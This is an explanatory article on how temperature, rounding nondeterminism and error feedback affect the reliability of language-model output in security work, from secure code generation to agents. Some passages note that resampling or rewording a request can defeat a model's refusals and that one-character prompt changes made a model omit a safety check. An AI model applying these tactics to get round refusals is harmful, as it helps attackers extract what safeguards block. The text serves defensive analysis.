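# How sampling randomness and error feedback affect the reliability of language model outputs in security work

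## What temperature, error feedback and reliability mean

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Engineers commonly try to make the answers more reliable in two ways. They can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, or they can tell the model what was wrong with an earlier answer and let it try again. Both methods matter in security work because models now write code, sort alerts and act on live systems, and a single bad answer may be enough for an attack to succeed.

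A developer might ask a model for a short Python program that reads XML files. XML lets a document define "entities", shorthand names that the parser replaces with other content, including content from files on the server's own disk. If the parser allows this, an attacker can read such a file by uploading a suitable document. The Python library lxml has an option, `resolve_entities=False`, that stops the replacement. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security consultancy IOActive, describes how a model might include the option in one run (one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to final output) and write equivalent code without it in another. Both programs read ordinary XML correctly, so testing only with ordinary XML won't reveal the difference. Flood uses the parser as an illustration, but 13.8% of the tests in the study did swing between a perfect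 security score and zero from run to run.

### How a model picks the next token

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The scores depend on all the text so far: the instructions, the user's request and whatever the model has already written. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, give the standard formula:

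$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token i, $p_i$ is its probability and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the top token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the original scores to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponentials are taken, and a temperature of 2 halves them to 1, 0.5 and 0.

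| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes some rows sum to slightly more than one.) A low temperature sharpens the distribution over tokens and a high one flattens it, but their ranking by probability never changes. The top token is about 7.4 times as likely as the second at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2.

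The software chooses a token by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and finding which token's range it falls in. At T = 1 in the example, a draw of 0.50 selects the first token, 0.80 the second and 0.95 the third. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the process repeats. Small chances add up over a whole answer. If each of the 300 tokens in a short program had a 0.5% chance of departing from the most likely path, 78% of programs would depart from it somewhere. Most departures would be harmless, such as a different variable name, but a few would drop a protective option.

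Random sampling has greater consequences when the text is a command. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps and sees the result of each action. In a toy example by Hydari and Iqbal, the next token names the action a customer-support agent will take. At T = 1, the probability is 0.64 for looking up the order, 0.20 for escalating the case, 0.14 for asking a question and 0.02 for denying the request. A security agent could choose between "collect more logs" and "disconnect this server" by the same kind of random draw, and the choice would affect everything it sees afterwards.

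### The other settings, and who controls them

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, with no random draw. Setting the temperature to zero is meant to do the same. The sampling formula divides by the temperature, which is impossible at zero, so software normally uses greedy decoding instead. However, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outputs of models served over the internet still varied at that setting.

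Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and draws from those. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.85, the three-token example keeps one token at T = 0.5, two at T = 1 and all three at T = 2. Both methods are meant to exclude the long tail of very unlikely tokens. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) points out that even at T = 1, sampling occasionally draws one of these tokens, which can spoil the text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that top-p has an advantage over top-k because a fixed k lets in gibberish when a few tokens hold most of the probability and excludes reasonable candidates when the probability is spread over many.

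A random seed is the number that starts the pseudo-random generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, and so the same output if the probabilities are also identical.

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes an entry for badly chosen values of temperature, top-p and top-k. The entry, *CWE-1434*, gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant with its temperature set to 1.5, above a default of 1. The higher temperature makes the assistant more likely to recommend a software package that does not exist, and an attacker who guesses the invented name can publish malicious code under it. *CWE-1434* suggests a temperature of 0.2 and an independent check that each package is real, but it says that no setting removes the risk completely and that nobody can know the best value without testing. Its September 2025 version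 notes that there were no clear examples of the weakness in the public record of vulnerabilities.

MITRE's advice assumes that the user can change the setting, which isn't possible on some recent models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) compared other models at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 but had to run OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini at 1.0. A team that relies on such a model has to improve reliability in other ways, such as using feedback or comparing several runs.

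### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is how often an output is correct, and consistency is how often repeated runs agree, whether or not they are correct. For example, a team could ask a model for the XML parser five times, mark each program safe or unsafe, and measure consistency as the share of pairs of runs with the same mark.

| Case | Safe programs out of five | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
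| Right every time | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong every time | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Right sometimes | 3 | 60% | 40% |

Reliability means how dependably a system gives correct and safe outputs over repeated runs, and it requires what the first row describes. Runs have to agree on the security outcome, not the wording, since two programs can look quite different and both be safe. If five runs produce three safe programs and two unsafe ones, four of the ten possible pairs agree.

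A single run is not enough to distinguish the rows. A safe program could come from the first or third row, and an unsafe program from the second or third. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compares C++ code written by models and by people, warns that security benchmarks that take one program per task may be attributing chance results to the model. It uses three independent programs from each model for each task.

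A low temperature makes answers repeat, but it can also make unsafe answers more likely. In the three-token example, suppose the token with score 2 begins a parser call without the protective option, and the token with score 1 begins a call with it. The safe version then appears in 24% of runs at T = 1 and in 12% at T = 0.5. Under greedy decoding it never appears, so every run produces the same unsafe call. If the two scores were swapped, greedy decoding would make every run safe.

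*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that the code a model is most likely to write is often insecure, because models learn from public code that contains many insecure practices. When the researchers asked GitHub Copilot for a function to encrypt data with AES, a standard cipher, the result used ECB mode, which leaves patterns in the data visible, and wrote the key into the program. In the researchers' account, deterministic decoding repeats patterns that are common in the training data, while sampling can produce rarer, safer ones. Their experiments used older models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, so the argument may not apply well to current models.

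*DeepGuard* (2026), a paper on training models to write secure code, argues the opposite. It says a low temperature keeps the model from choosing improbable continuations, which are often the vulnerable ones. Both claims can be true, for different models or different tasks. Which one applies depends on whether the safe version is already the most probable, and temperature doesn't change that.

When a model repeats a wrong answer, both attackers and defenders can use the repetition. MITRE observes that the same model may regularly invent the same package name, which lets an attacker register the name in advance. A defender can find the mistake once and write a rule against it.

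### Error feedback

Error feedback is information about a fault in earlier output, given to the model before it tries again. In self-review, the model criticises and revises its own work without outside information. External feedback comes from a source other than the model, such as a failed test, a record of what the program did when it ran, or an alert from a static analyser, which is a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. For the XML parser, self-review might mean prompting the model again to look for security problems, whereas an analyser would report the line that creates the parser and name the weakness.

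Lunghi and colleagues draw the same distinction, calling the two sources internal and external. Self-review needs no extra tool, but it is limited by the model's judgement. If the model failed to account for XML entities when it wrote the parser, it may also miss them when it reviews the code. An analyser does not depend on the model's judgement, but it can report only the problems its rules describe.

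A first attempt has also become harder to separate from a self-review, because some models may already review their work before giving a single answer. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 verifies its own work without being told to, and advises developers to delete old prompts that ask for a check because they now cause too much checking.

Changing the temperature changes only T in the softmax formula, whereas feedback changes the scores, because it becomes part of the text that the model reads. In the parser example, the unsafe token has score 2 and the safe token has score 1. If an analyser's alert raises the safe token's score to 3, its probability at T = 1 rises from 0.24 to 0.71. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 then raises it to 0.88. These invented numbers show why the same low temperature can make an error more likely before feedback and the correction more likely after it. Misleading feedback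 would make the unsafe token more likely in the same way.

Developers can also use errors to train a model. Training changes the model's parameters, and the change persists across all later conversations. Lee and colleagues did this by adjusting a small share of each model's parameters on a collection of secure code. Training requires access to the parameters, which customers of a hosted model do not normally have. Feedback in the prompt works with any model that accepts text, but its effect lasts only while the feedback remains in the text the model reads. From here on, "error feedback" means feedback in the prompt.

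### Which mistakes cost most

"Security work" covers six kinds of task, and the expensive mistake differs from one to the next.

| Task | The costly error |
|---|---|
| Writing secure code | A program that works but lacks a protection |
| Finding flaws in code | A real flaw that the model passes over |
| Judging threats | A real attack that the model labels harmless |
| Responding to incidents | An action that cuts off a healthy system or leaves the intruder inside |
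| Testing defences | An attack on a system outside the agreed scope, or a clean report on a weak defence |
| Refusing harmful requests | One helpful answer to an attacker |

False alarms also do harm, mostly by wasting the time of the people who investigate them, and an analyst who has seen too many will start to ignore real alarms.

Randomness can help a team find bugs, but it makes refusals less reliable. If one run misses a bug, another may find it, and a person or a test can confirm it. With refusals, the attacker chooses how many times to ask. If a model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, the probability that it complies at least once in 100 attempts is 63%. Writing code falls between these two cases, because the developer usually keeps one program and uses it whether that sample was good or bad.

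### What a human reviewer catches

In most organisations, a person still has a chance to catch some of these errors before they do harm. The reviewer mainly adds knowledge of what the system is for. Consider a function that returns an invoice when given its number but never checks whether the invoice belongs to the person asking. No single line looks dangerous. Lunghi and colleagues list missing authorisation checks of this kind among the flaws that pattern-based analysers cannot detect, along with flaws in business logic and flaws that depend on how the program behaves when it runs. A reviewer who knows the product can ask who is allowed to see an invoice. Similarly, an analyst may know that a strange login belongs to a colleague who is travelling, and an operator may know that the server an agent wants to disconnect runs a hospital's appointment system.

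Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experienced security experts often overlooked vulnerabilities in AI-generated code. Part of the difficulty is the volume of code to review. For Lee and colleagues' own dataset, three experts examined 17,907 suspect pieces of code in three weeks, or about 400 each per day if they divided the work evenly and worked five-day weeks.

Lunghi and colleagues note that generated code now enters automated build-and-release systems with less human review. A common compromise is to check only a sample of the output. This works quite well when a model makes the same mistake every time, because a reviewer who can recognise the flaw will find it in the first program they open. Spot checks work badly when the mistake appears only some of the time. If one program in ten lacks a protection, a reviewer who opens ten programs at random has a 35% chance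 of seeing no fault.

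## Why identical prompts give different answers, even at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero often fails to make a model produce the same program from the same prompt. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but rounding makes the scores that decide the top token differ very slightly from one run to the next. A developer who sees a flaw in one generated program out of ten therefore can't rely on temperature zero to make every run include the flaw or every run omit it.

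### How the order of a sum changes the result

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which it stores as 1,010.

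Real hardware makes smaller errors of the same kind. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes a short program that adds eight numbers whose true total is zero. Across 10,000 random orderings, the program produced 102 different totals. A language model performs sums like this constantly, since every entry in a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, and each token's score comes from a long chain of such multiplications.

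### Other people's requests change the order

Models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores work in parallel and can finish in an unpredictable order. The operations a model needs to generate text rarely add up the cores' results in the order they arrive, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same answers twice. Thinking Machines Lab thinks a common explanation, that the variation comes from adding results as they arrive, is mostly wrong. Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

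To save time, a server groups requests from many users into a batch and processes them together, so each user controls only part of the batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute a whole sum alone. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines their partial totals. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The answer to one person's prompt therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is, although no information passes between users. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of a widely used program for serving models, also identifies varying batch size as the largest cause of differing answers.

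Most of these rounding differences have no effect on the text, but they can change it when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If one token scores 10.002 and another 10.001, a shift of 0.002 in either score can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other token. The model computes every later score from text that includes this token, so the two answers may end up very different.

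Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The engineers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

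Both birthplaces are correct, so the first difference between the outputs was harmless. In the XML example from the previous section, another token could be almost as probable as the one that begins `resolve_entities=False`, and server load would then determine whether the program was safe.

### What it costs to fix the order

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab uses one fixed procedure for every batch, even where another would be faster. The attention step, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, is harder because the software often has to split a long sum to keep the chip busy. Ordinary software might split 1,000 items into four groups of 250 one time and a different number of groups the next. The batch-invariant version fixes the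 group size, so 1,000 items always become three groups of 256 and one of 232.

With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but the server ran more slowly. In a separate test on one GPU, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with the standard software. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, 62% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into speed at that point, and LMSYS has since built on the method, so the slowdown is probably smaller today than in these 2025 tests.

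Only whoever runs the server can apply the remedy. A bank that hosts an open-weight model could do so, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the provider. Even with the remedy, a different GPU, a new software version or any change to the prompt may change the result. Many security prompts contain timestamps or new log entries, so they rarely repeat exactly.

### Which tokens are at risk

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities vary between runs before the text itself differs. The researchers tested four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3-VL and a DeepSeek reasoning model) on ten questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They ran each question 50 times alongside other questions, in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16, on three Nvidia GPUs and one Huawei chip. At each step they recorded the probabilities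 of the ten most likely tokens, and they stopped comparing once any run chose a different token, so all the compared runs had the same preceding text.

About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The first figure makes the models look more stable than they are, because most of the ten candidates at any step have almost no chance of being selected. Fu and colleagues found hardly any variation in probabilities near 0 or 1 and much more in those between about 0.2 and 0.8.

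This pattern arises because the raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but softmax turns the same change in score into different changes in probability. With two candidate tokens, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.025 and a probability of 0.2 by 0.016, but a probability of 0.99 changes by only 0.001. Rounding therefore barely affects the probabilities when a model is nearly certain of its next token.

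The variation grew with batch size but was about the same on all four chips. It was also similar across four versions of Gemma 3 ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that when one model's answers vary more than another's, it is probably because that model faces more close choices or writes longer answers. Their tests used general-knowledge questions in English on single GPUs, so they don't show how often close choices arise in code or security analysis.

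These results also explain why lowering the temperature can't remove the problem. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and temperature has no effect on that ranking. At temperature zero the model always picks the top-ranked token, so a tiny rounding difference can change which token it outputs.

At temperatures above zero, rounding can make two runs differ even when they use the same random seed. If a token has a probability of 0.50 in one run and 0.52 in the next, both runs draw the same random number, but about 2% of possible draws select different tokens. After 100 such choices, 87% of these pairs of runs would have diverged.

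### How many different answers appear

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured variation in finished answers instead of probabilities, dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. The study compared gpt-4o-mini, hosted by OpenAI, with llama3.1-8b running on a single local GPU. The prompts were everyday requests, such as advice on starting a vegetable garden or a haiku about rain. One set had 100 prompts, which each model answered 30 times under each condition, and another had 25 prompts with 20 repeats.

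| Condition | gpt-4o-mini | llama3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, temperature 0 | 0.240 | 0.093 |
| Slightly reworded prompt, temperature 0 | 0.572 | 0.274 |
| Same prompt, temperature 0.7 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

These scores are the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs, so a perfectly repeatable model would score 0.033 over 30 runs, not zero. Over 30 runs, 0.24 means about seven distinct answers and 0.093 means about three. The score doesn't show how often outputs differ, although Nicholson describes the first result as different outputs "roughly one quarter of the time". With seven distinct answers, 63% of pairs of runs would agree if one answer appeared 24 times and the other six appeared once each, but only 11% would agree if all seven appeared in roughly equal numbers.

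The comparison can't show why the two models differ, because they were also hosted differently. Nicholson ran llama3.1-8b with a batch size of one and fixed seeds, so a varying batch size cannot explain its three different texts. One possible cause is caching, since Thinking Machines Lab points out that reusing stored work from an earlier request can also change the order of addition. Nicholson doesn't test this. The study also measures only wording, so some of the "different" answers may have meant the same thing.

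Even so, the gap between the rows is large. At temperature zero, replacing a few words with synonyms more than doubled the number of distinct answers from either model. Raising the temperature to 0.7 made almost every answer unique. At ordinary settings, rounding causes much less variation than sampling or the wording of the prompt.

### How small differences compound

A small chance of disagreement at each step becomes a large one over a long task. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, put a limit on how often two runs can match. Their August 2026 paper concerns agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Suppose that an agent makes L decisions in a run, and that no single decision comes out the same in two runs with probability above k. Then

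$$P(\text{two runs agree on every decision}) \le k^L$$

If two runs that have agreed so far have at most a 99% chance of agreeing on the next decision, they will agree on all of 100 decisions at most 37% of the time, and on all of 500 at most 0.7%.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the decisions are independent, and they may not be. Suppose a server is busy half the time and quiet the other half, and its state determines the outcome of every near-tie in a run. Two runs then have a 50% chance of agreeing on any one decision and the same chance of agreeing on all of them, because runs in the same state match from start to finish. For ten decisions, the formula would give a limit of 0.1%, far below the actual 50%. The limit does hold without independence if k is redefined as the highest chance of agreement at any step between two runs that have agreed on everything so far.

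The Feynman experiment is a rough check of the formula on real text. At token 103, two randomly chosen runs would agree with probability 0.984. If all 1,000 tokens carried the same risk of disagreement, two complete answers would match about once in nine million pairs. The published counts (80 distinct texts, the most common appearing 78 times) imply that between 2% and 7% of pairs matched. The formula still holds, because the first 102 tokens never varied, which puts k at or very near 1 and the limit at or near 100%, but a limit that high is barely informative. Four to six evenly balanced choices would be enough to produce the observed disagreement, so for text at temperature zero, the number of near-ties matters much more than the number of tokens.

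Noumi and colleagues argue from their formula that lowering the temperature is less effective than removing decisions from the model, for example by sorting files with a fixed rule. They don't measure this, and whether it holds depends on the starting temperature. In the three-token example from the previous section, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, two runs choose the same token 51% of the time at T = 1 and 77% of the time at T = 0.5. Over ten such decisions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance that two runs match completely from 0.1% to about 7%. Keeping the temperature at 1 and removing five of the ten decisions raises it only to 3.5%. An agent that already runs at a low temperature has less to gain from lowering it further, so the argument for fixed rules is stronger in that case.

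Most users also don't need two runs to match completely, because the runs can take different routes to the same findings. Noumi and colleagues suggest measuring agreement by dividing the number of flaws that both runs found by the number that either found. If one run reports flaws A, B and C and another reports B, C and D, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The same arithmetic applies to whole runs. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, then over n runs

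$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n \qquad P(\text{every run succeeds}) = p^n$$

| Success rate of one run | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |

If an agent breaks into a certain kind of server in 30% of attempts, an attacker who runs it ten times will get in at least once 97% of the time. About seven of the ten attempts will fail, but the failures matter little unless someone notices them. A defender who uses an equally unreliable agent to remove an intruder from ten machines needs all ten runs to work, because one missed machine leaves the intruder inside. All ten will succeed about six times in a million. To clear all ten machines 95% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of 99.5% on each.

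A success rate averaged over many tasks can make both calculations misleading. An agent that scores 30% might solve each task in 30% of runs, or it might always solve 30% of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the second case, repeating a task doesn't change the result, so for a task picked at random, the chance of at least one success in ten runs and the chance of ten successes are both 30%. Developers can tell the two cases apart only by running each task several times.

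At temperature zero, repeated attempts tend to produce the same few answers, so ten tries may achieve little more than one. An attacker can get more varied answers by rewording the request. In Nicholson's data for gpt-4o-mini at temperature zero, rewording raised the number of distinct answers in 30 runs from about seven to about 17.

### Which services still offer a temperature setting

Many recent models don't let the customer choose a temperature. OpenAI made this change with GPT-5 in 2025. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message in which a small version of GPT-5 rejects a temperature of 0.2 because it supports only the default value of 1. According to a table users compiled in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, generally don't accept sampling settings.

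The same table lists GPT-5.2 as an exception that accepts temperature and top-p when the developer turns reasoning off by setting its effort to "none". According to a later forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature by default and GPT-5.5 does not, because their default reasoning levels differ. Code that works with one version can therefore fail with the next. A team may also have to give up reasoning, and perhaps some accuracy, to control the temperature. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, the reseller APIYI tells customers who use the older Chat interface to delete the temperature setting from their requests.

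Anthropic has removed the temperature and top-p settings in stages. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted one or the other but not both, according to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any value but the default, as the previous section described. The documentation for LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many providers, lists the same restriction for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026.

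OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies, handles the restriction differently. It says that it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* gives the same rule for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who asks for temperature zero through OpenRouter will therefore get an ordinary answer and no warning that the setting had no effect. The developer can check for this by sending the same open-ended request 20 times. Going by Nicholson's tests, 20 runs of gpt-4o-mini would give about five different texts at temperature zero and almost 20 at 0.7.

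## Experiments that change the temperature while models write code

Published experiments support opposite choices for developers who can still set the temperature. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote far more secure code at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 than at zero. *DeepGuard* found that the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 11.77 percentage points when the temperature was lowered from 0.8 to 0.1. The two studies used different models and definitions of secure code. A third test, on 20 models, found that temperature made very little difference to security.

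### Large gains at high temperatures

Lee and colleagues tested eight code-writing models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. They used 81 prompts, each asking for a Python program in which one of 13 weaknesses often appears. One example is SQL injection, where an attacker's input changes a database command. Each model wrote one program per prompt at each of six temperatures. A program counted as secure if it compiled and three static analysers found nothing wrong with it.

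The researchers tested each model in its original form and after seven kinds of security training. The most successful was prompt-tuning, which leaves the model unchanged but learns a short sequence of numbers to place in front of every prompt. Averaged over the eight models, the share of programs that compiled and passed the analysers rose at every step:

| Temperature | Original models | After prompt-tuning |
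|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 78% |
| 1.0 | 68% | 83% |

Among the original models, CodeGen2 16B gained the most between the two extremes, from 35.8% to 80.2%, and CodeGen 6B gained the least, from 27.2% to 42.0%. The gain was larger for injection flaws (42.1 points) than for passwords written into the program (19.8 points).

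Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to variety. The ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens rose from 0.42 at a temperature of 0 to 0.67 at 1. The frequency of rare secure patterns (those found in under 5% of the training data) in the generated code rose from 12.4% to 28.7%. The increase in rare secure patterns fits their theory quite well, but the higher token ratio is weaker evidence, because a higher temperature produces more varied text whether or not that variety makes the code secure.

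Broken code could count as secure in this study, because compiling a Python program checks little more than its syntax. A program that ignored half the request could still pass. The researchers reviewed 200 outputs at a temperature of 1 and judged that 94.5% did what the prompt asked, but they give no matching figure for low temperatures. The 94.5% is also surprisingly high, since the original versions of these models solved only 10% to 35% of HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, on the first attempt.

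Programs that failed to compile counted against a model, so part of the gain may come from better syntax. With the original CodeLlama 7B, 30 more programs out of 81 passed at a temperature of 1 than at zero. Across all six temperatures, 81 of its 486 programs failed to compile. If enough of those failures happened at zero, they would explain the whole gain. Compilation failures can't explain the whole gain for the prompt-tuned CodeGen2 16B, which gained 33 programs but had only 22 failures across all temperatures. Lee and colleagues say the effect remains after controlling for compilation, but they don't give the figures.

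These limits are approximate because the published totals are inconsistent. The prompt-tuned CodeGen2 16B averages 71.4% over the six temperatures, but the paper reports 80.86% for the same 486 programs combined.

### Better results at low temperatures

*DeepGuard* describes a way to make a model write safer code by training it on pairs of vulnerable and secure programs and adjusting its token scores while it writes. For example, the adjustment lowers the score of `format`, which programs often use to paste a user's input into a command, and raises the score of `subprocess`, part of a safer way to run commands.

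The researchers tested temperature on only one model, Seed-Coder-8B, after this hardening. They used 18 tasks in Python and C (their appendix lists 17) and generated 100 programs per task. They measured the functional-and-secure rate, which is the share of programs that passed functional tests, which check that a program does its job, and in which the static analyser CodeQL found no flaw.

| Temperature | Programs that work | Secure programs among those that work | Functional-and-secure rate |
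|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 77.65% | 88.79% | 68.94% |
| 0.4 | 82.24% | 90.84% | 74.71% |
| 0.1 | 86.59% | 93.21% | 80.71% |

The last column is the product of the other two. If the lower temperature had changed only the share of working programs, the functional-and-secure rate would have risen from 68.9% to 76.9%. That increase is about two thirds of the total gain. Low temperature mostly helped this model write programs that worked, and it made the working programs somewhat safer.

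One task shows how much the functional test matters. The task is to produce a web page that greets the user by name, with the greeting in HTML paragraph tags. The original model wrote a program that correctly neutralised any malicious script in the name but left out the tags. The program failed the functional test, but Lee and colleagues would probably have counted it as secure.

In the *DeepGuard* experiment, switching off the score adjustments at temperature 0.1 cut the share of working programs that were secure from 93.2% to 72.5%. The adjustments seem to make many safe tokens the most likely choice, which is when a low temperature helps. The experiment therefore doesn't show how temperature affects an ordinary model.

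### Twenty models at five temperatures

Flood ran a broader test for the consultancy IOActive, covering 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models, at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Automated detectors searched each program for insecure patterns and gave it 0 points for an exploitable flaw, 1 for partial protection and 2 for adequate protection. The study had no functional tests, so broken code could count as secure here too. Pattern detectors also miss some kinds of flaw altogether.

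Temperature had little effect on total scores. The gap between a model's scores at its best and worst temperatures averaged 1.6 points, ranging from 0.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3.1 for Qwen 3 Coder. The choice of model made more difference, with scores at a temperature of 1 ranging from 54.7% to 65%.

Random variation between runs could produce gaps of this size. Flood ran each model five times at a temperature of 1 without changing anything, and the gap between the best and worst run averaged 6.65 points. The gap was 3 points for the steadiest models and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Coder 33B. GPT-4 scored 64% in one run and 74% in another. A team that tested two temperatures only once each could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of temperature.

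The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the repeated runs probably used fewer prompts than the temperature test. GPT-5.2 averaged 77% in the repeated runs but scored only 59.3% at the same temperature in the temperature test. The report mentions 160 code samples, while eight of the temperature test's 20 scores at 0.2 exactly match those in IOActive's main ranking, which used 730 prompts. Scores vary less by chance when there are more prompts. If the repeated runs used 160 prompts and the temperature test used 730, the expected gap between five identical runs would shrink from 6.65 points to about 3.1 at the larger size. That is still about twice the average gap between temperatures, so for a typical model the effect of temperature can't be distinguished from noise.

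Across all 20 models, temperature seems to have a small effect. Seventeen scored higher at a temperature of 1 than at 0, two scored lower and one scored the same. If temperature made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The average gain was only 0.6 points, though, and the code may not have been more secure. Without functional tests, the results don't rule out that high temperatures simply produced more broken or unusual programs that don't match the detectors' patterns.

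The stable totals also hide the 13.8% of tests, mentioned earlier, that got full marks in some runs and zero in others. The totals stayed stable because changes in opposite directions cancelled out and about two thirds of the tests hardly varied between runs.

These figures only weakly support Flood's conclusion that temperature is "a significant security parameter". Some of the report's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives the largest temperature effect as 3.19, 3.2 and 3.4 points in different places. It also lists zero as the best temperature for GPT-5.2, with a score of 65.51%, but its main table gives 59.3% at zero, one of that model's two lowest scores.

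### Repairing ordinary bugs

*Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models* (Er, İlhan and Kuran, 2025) studied bug repair rather than security. The researchers gave GPT-4 20 faulty Python programs from QuixBugs, a collection of short algorithms with known errors, and asked it to fix each one three times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Their output equivalence score fell from 0.70 to 0.67 and then 0.62 as the temperature rose.

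The score measures accuracy, although its name suggests agreement between runs. The published tables count fixes that passed the tests, with totals of 42, 40 and 37 out of 60, and a drop of five could easily be chance. Consistency didn't clearly fall either. At a temperature of zero, seven of the 20 programs received a mixture of working and failed fixes, compared with six at 0.5. GPT-4 fixed two programs once in three attempts at zero and every time at 1.

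Er and colleagues also report that the text of the fixes became less similar at high temperatures, but the change was very small. Their similarity values for the 20 programs average 0.74, 0.74 and 0.73, where 1 means identical text. The clearest result is that the model produced a mixture of good and bad fixes at a temperature of zero, so that setting did not make this hosted model dependable even on short, familiar problems.

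### Changing a single character in the prompt

Prompt wording can change the security of a program even when the temperature is zero. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made tiny changes to prompts and checked the effect on the code. They tested three open-weight models with 30 to 70 billion parameters on 108 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, each with a functional test and a security test.

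The researchers made 18 changes at each token of a prompt, some replacing one character, some replacing three, and some swapping the whole token for a similar one. One prompt asked DeepSeek-Coder for a function to unpack an archive. The original program checked that every file would stay inside the chosen folder. When a "V" replaced the comma after "otherwise", the model left out that check, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the computer.

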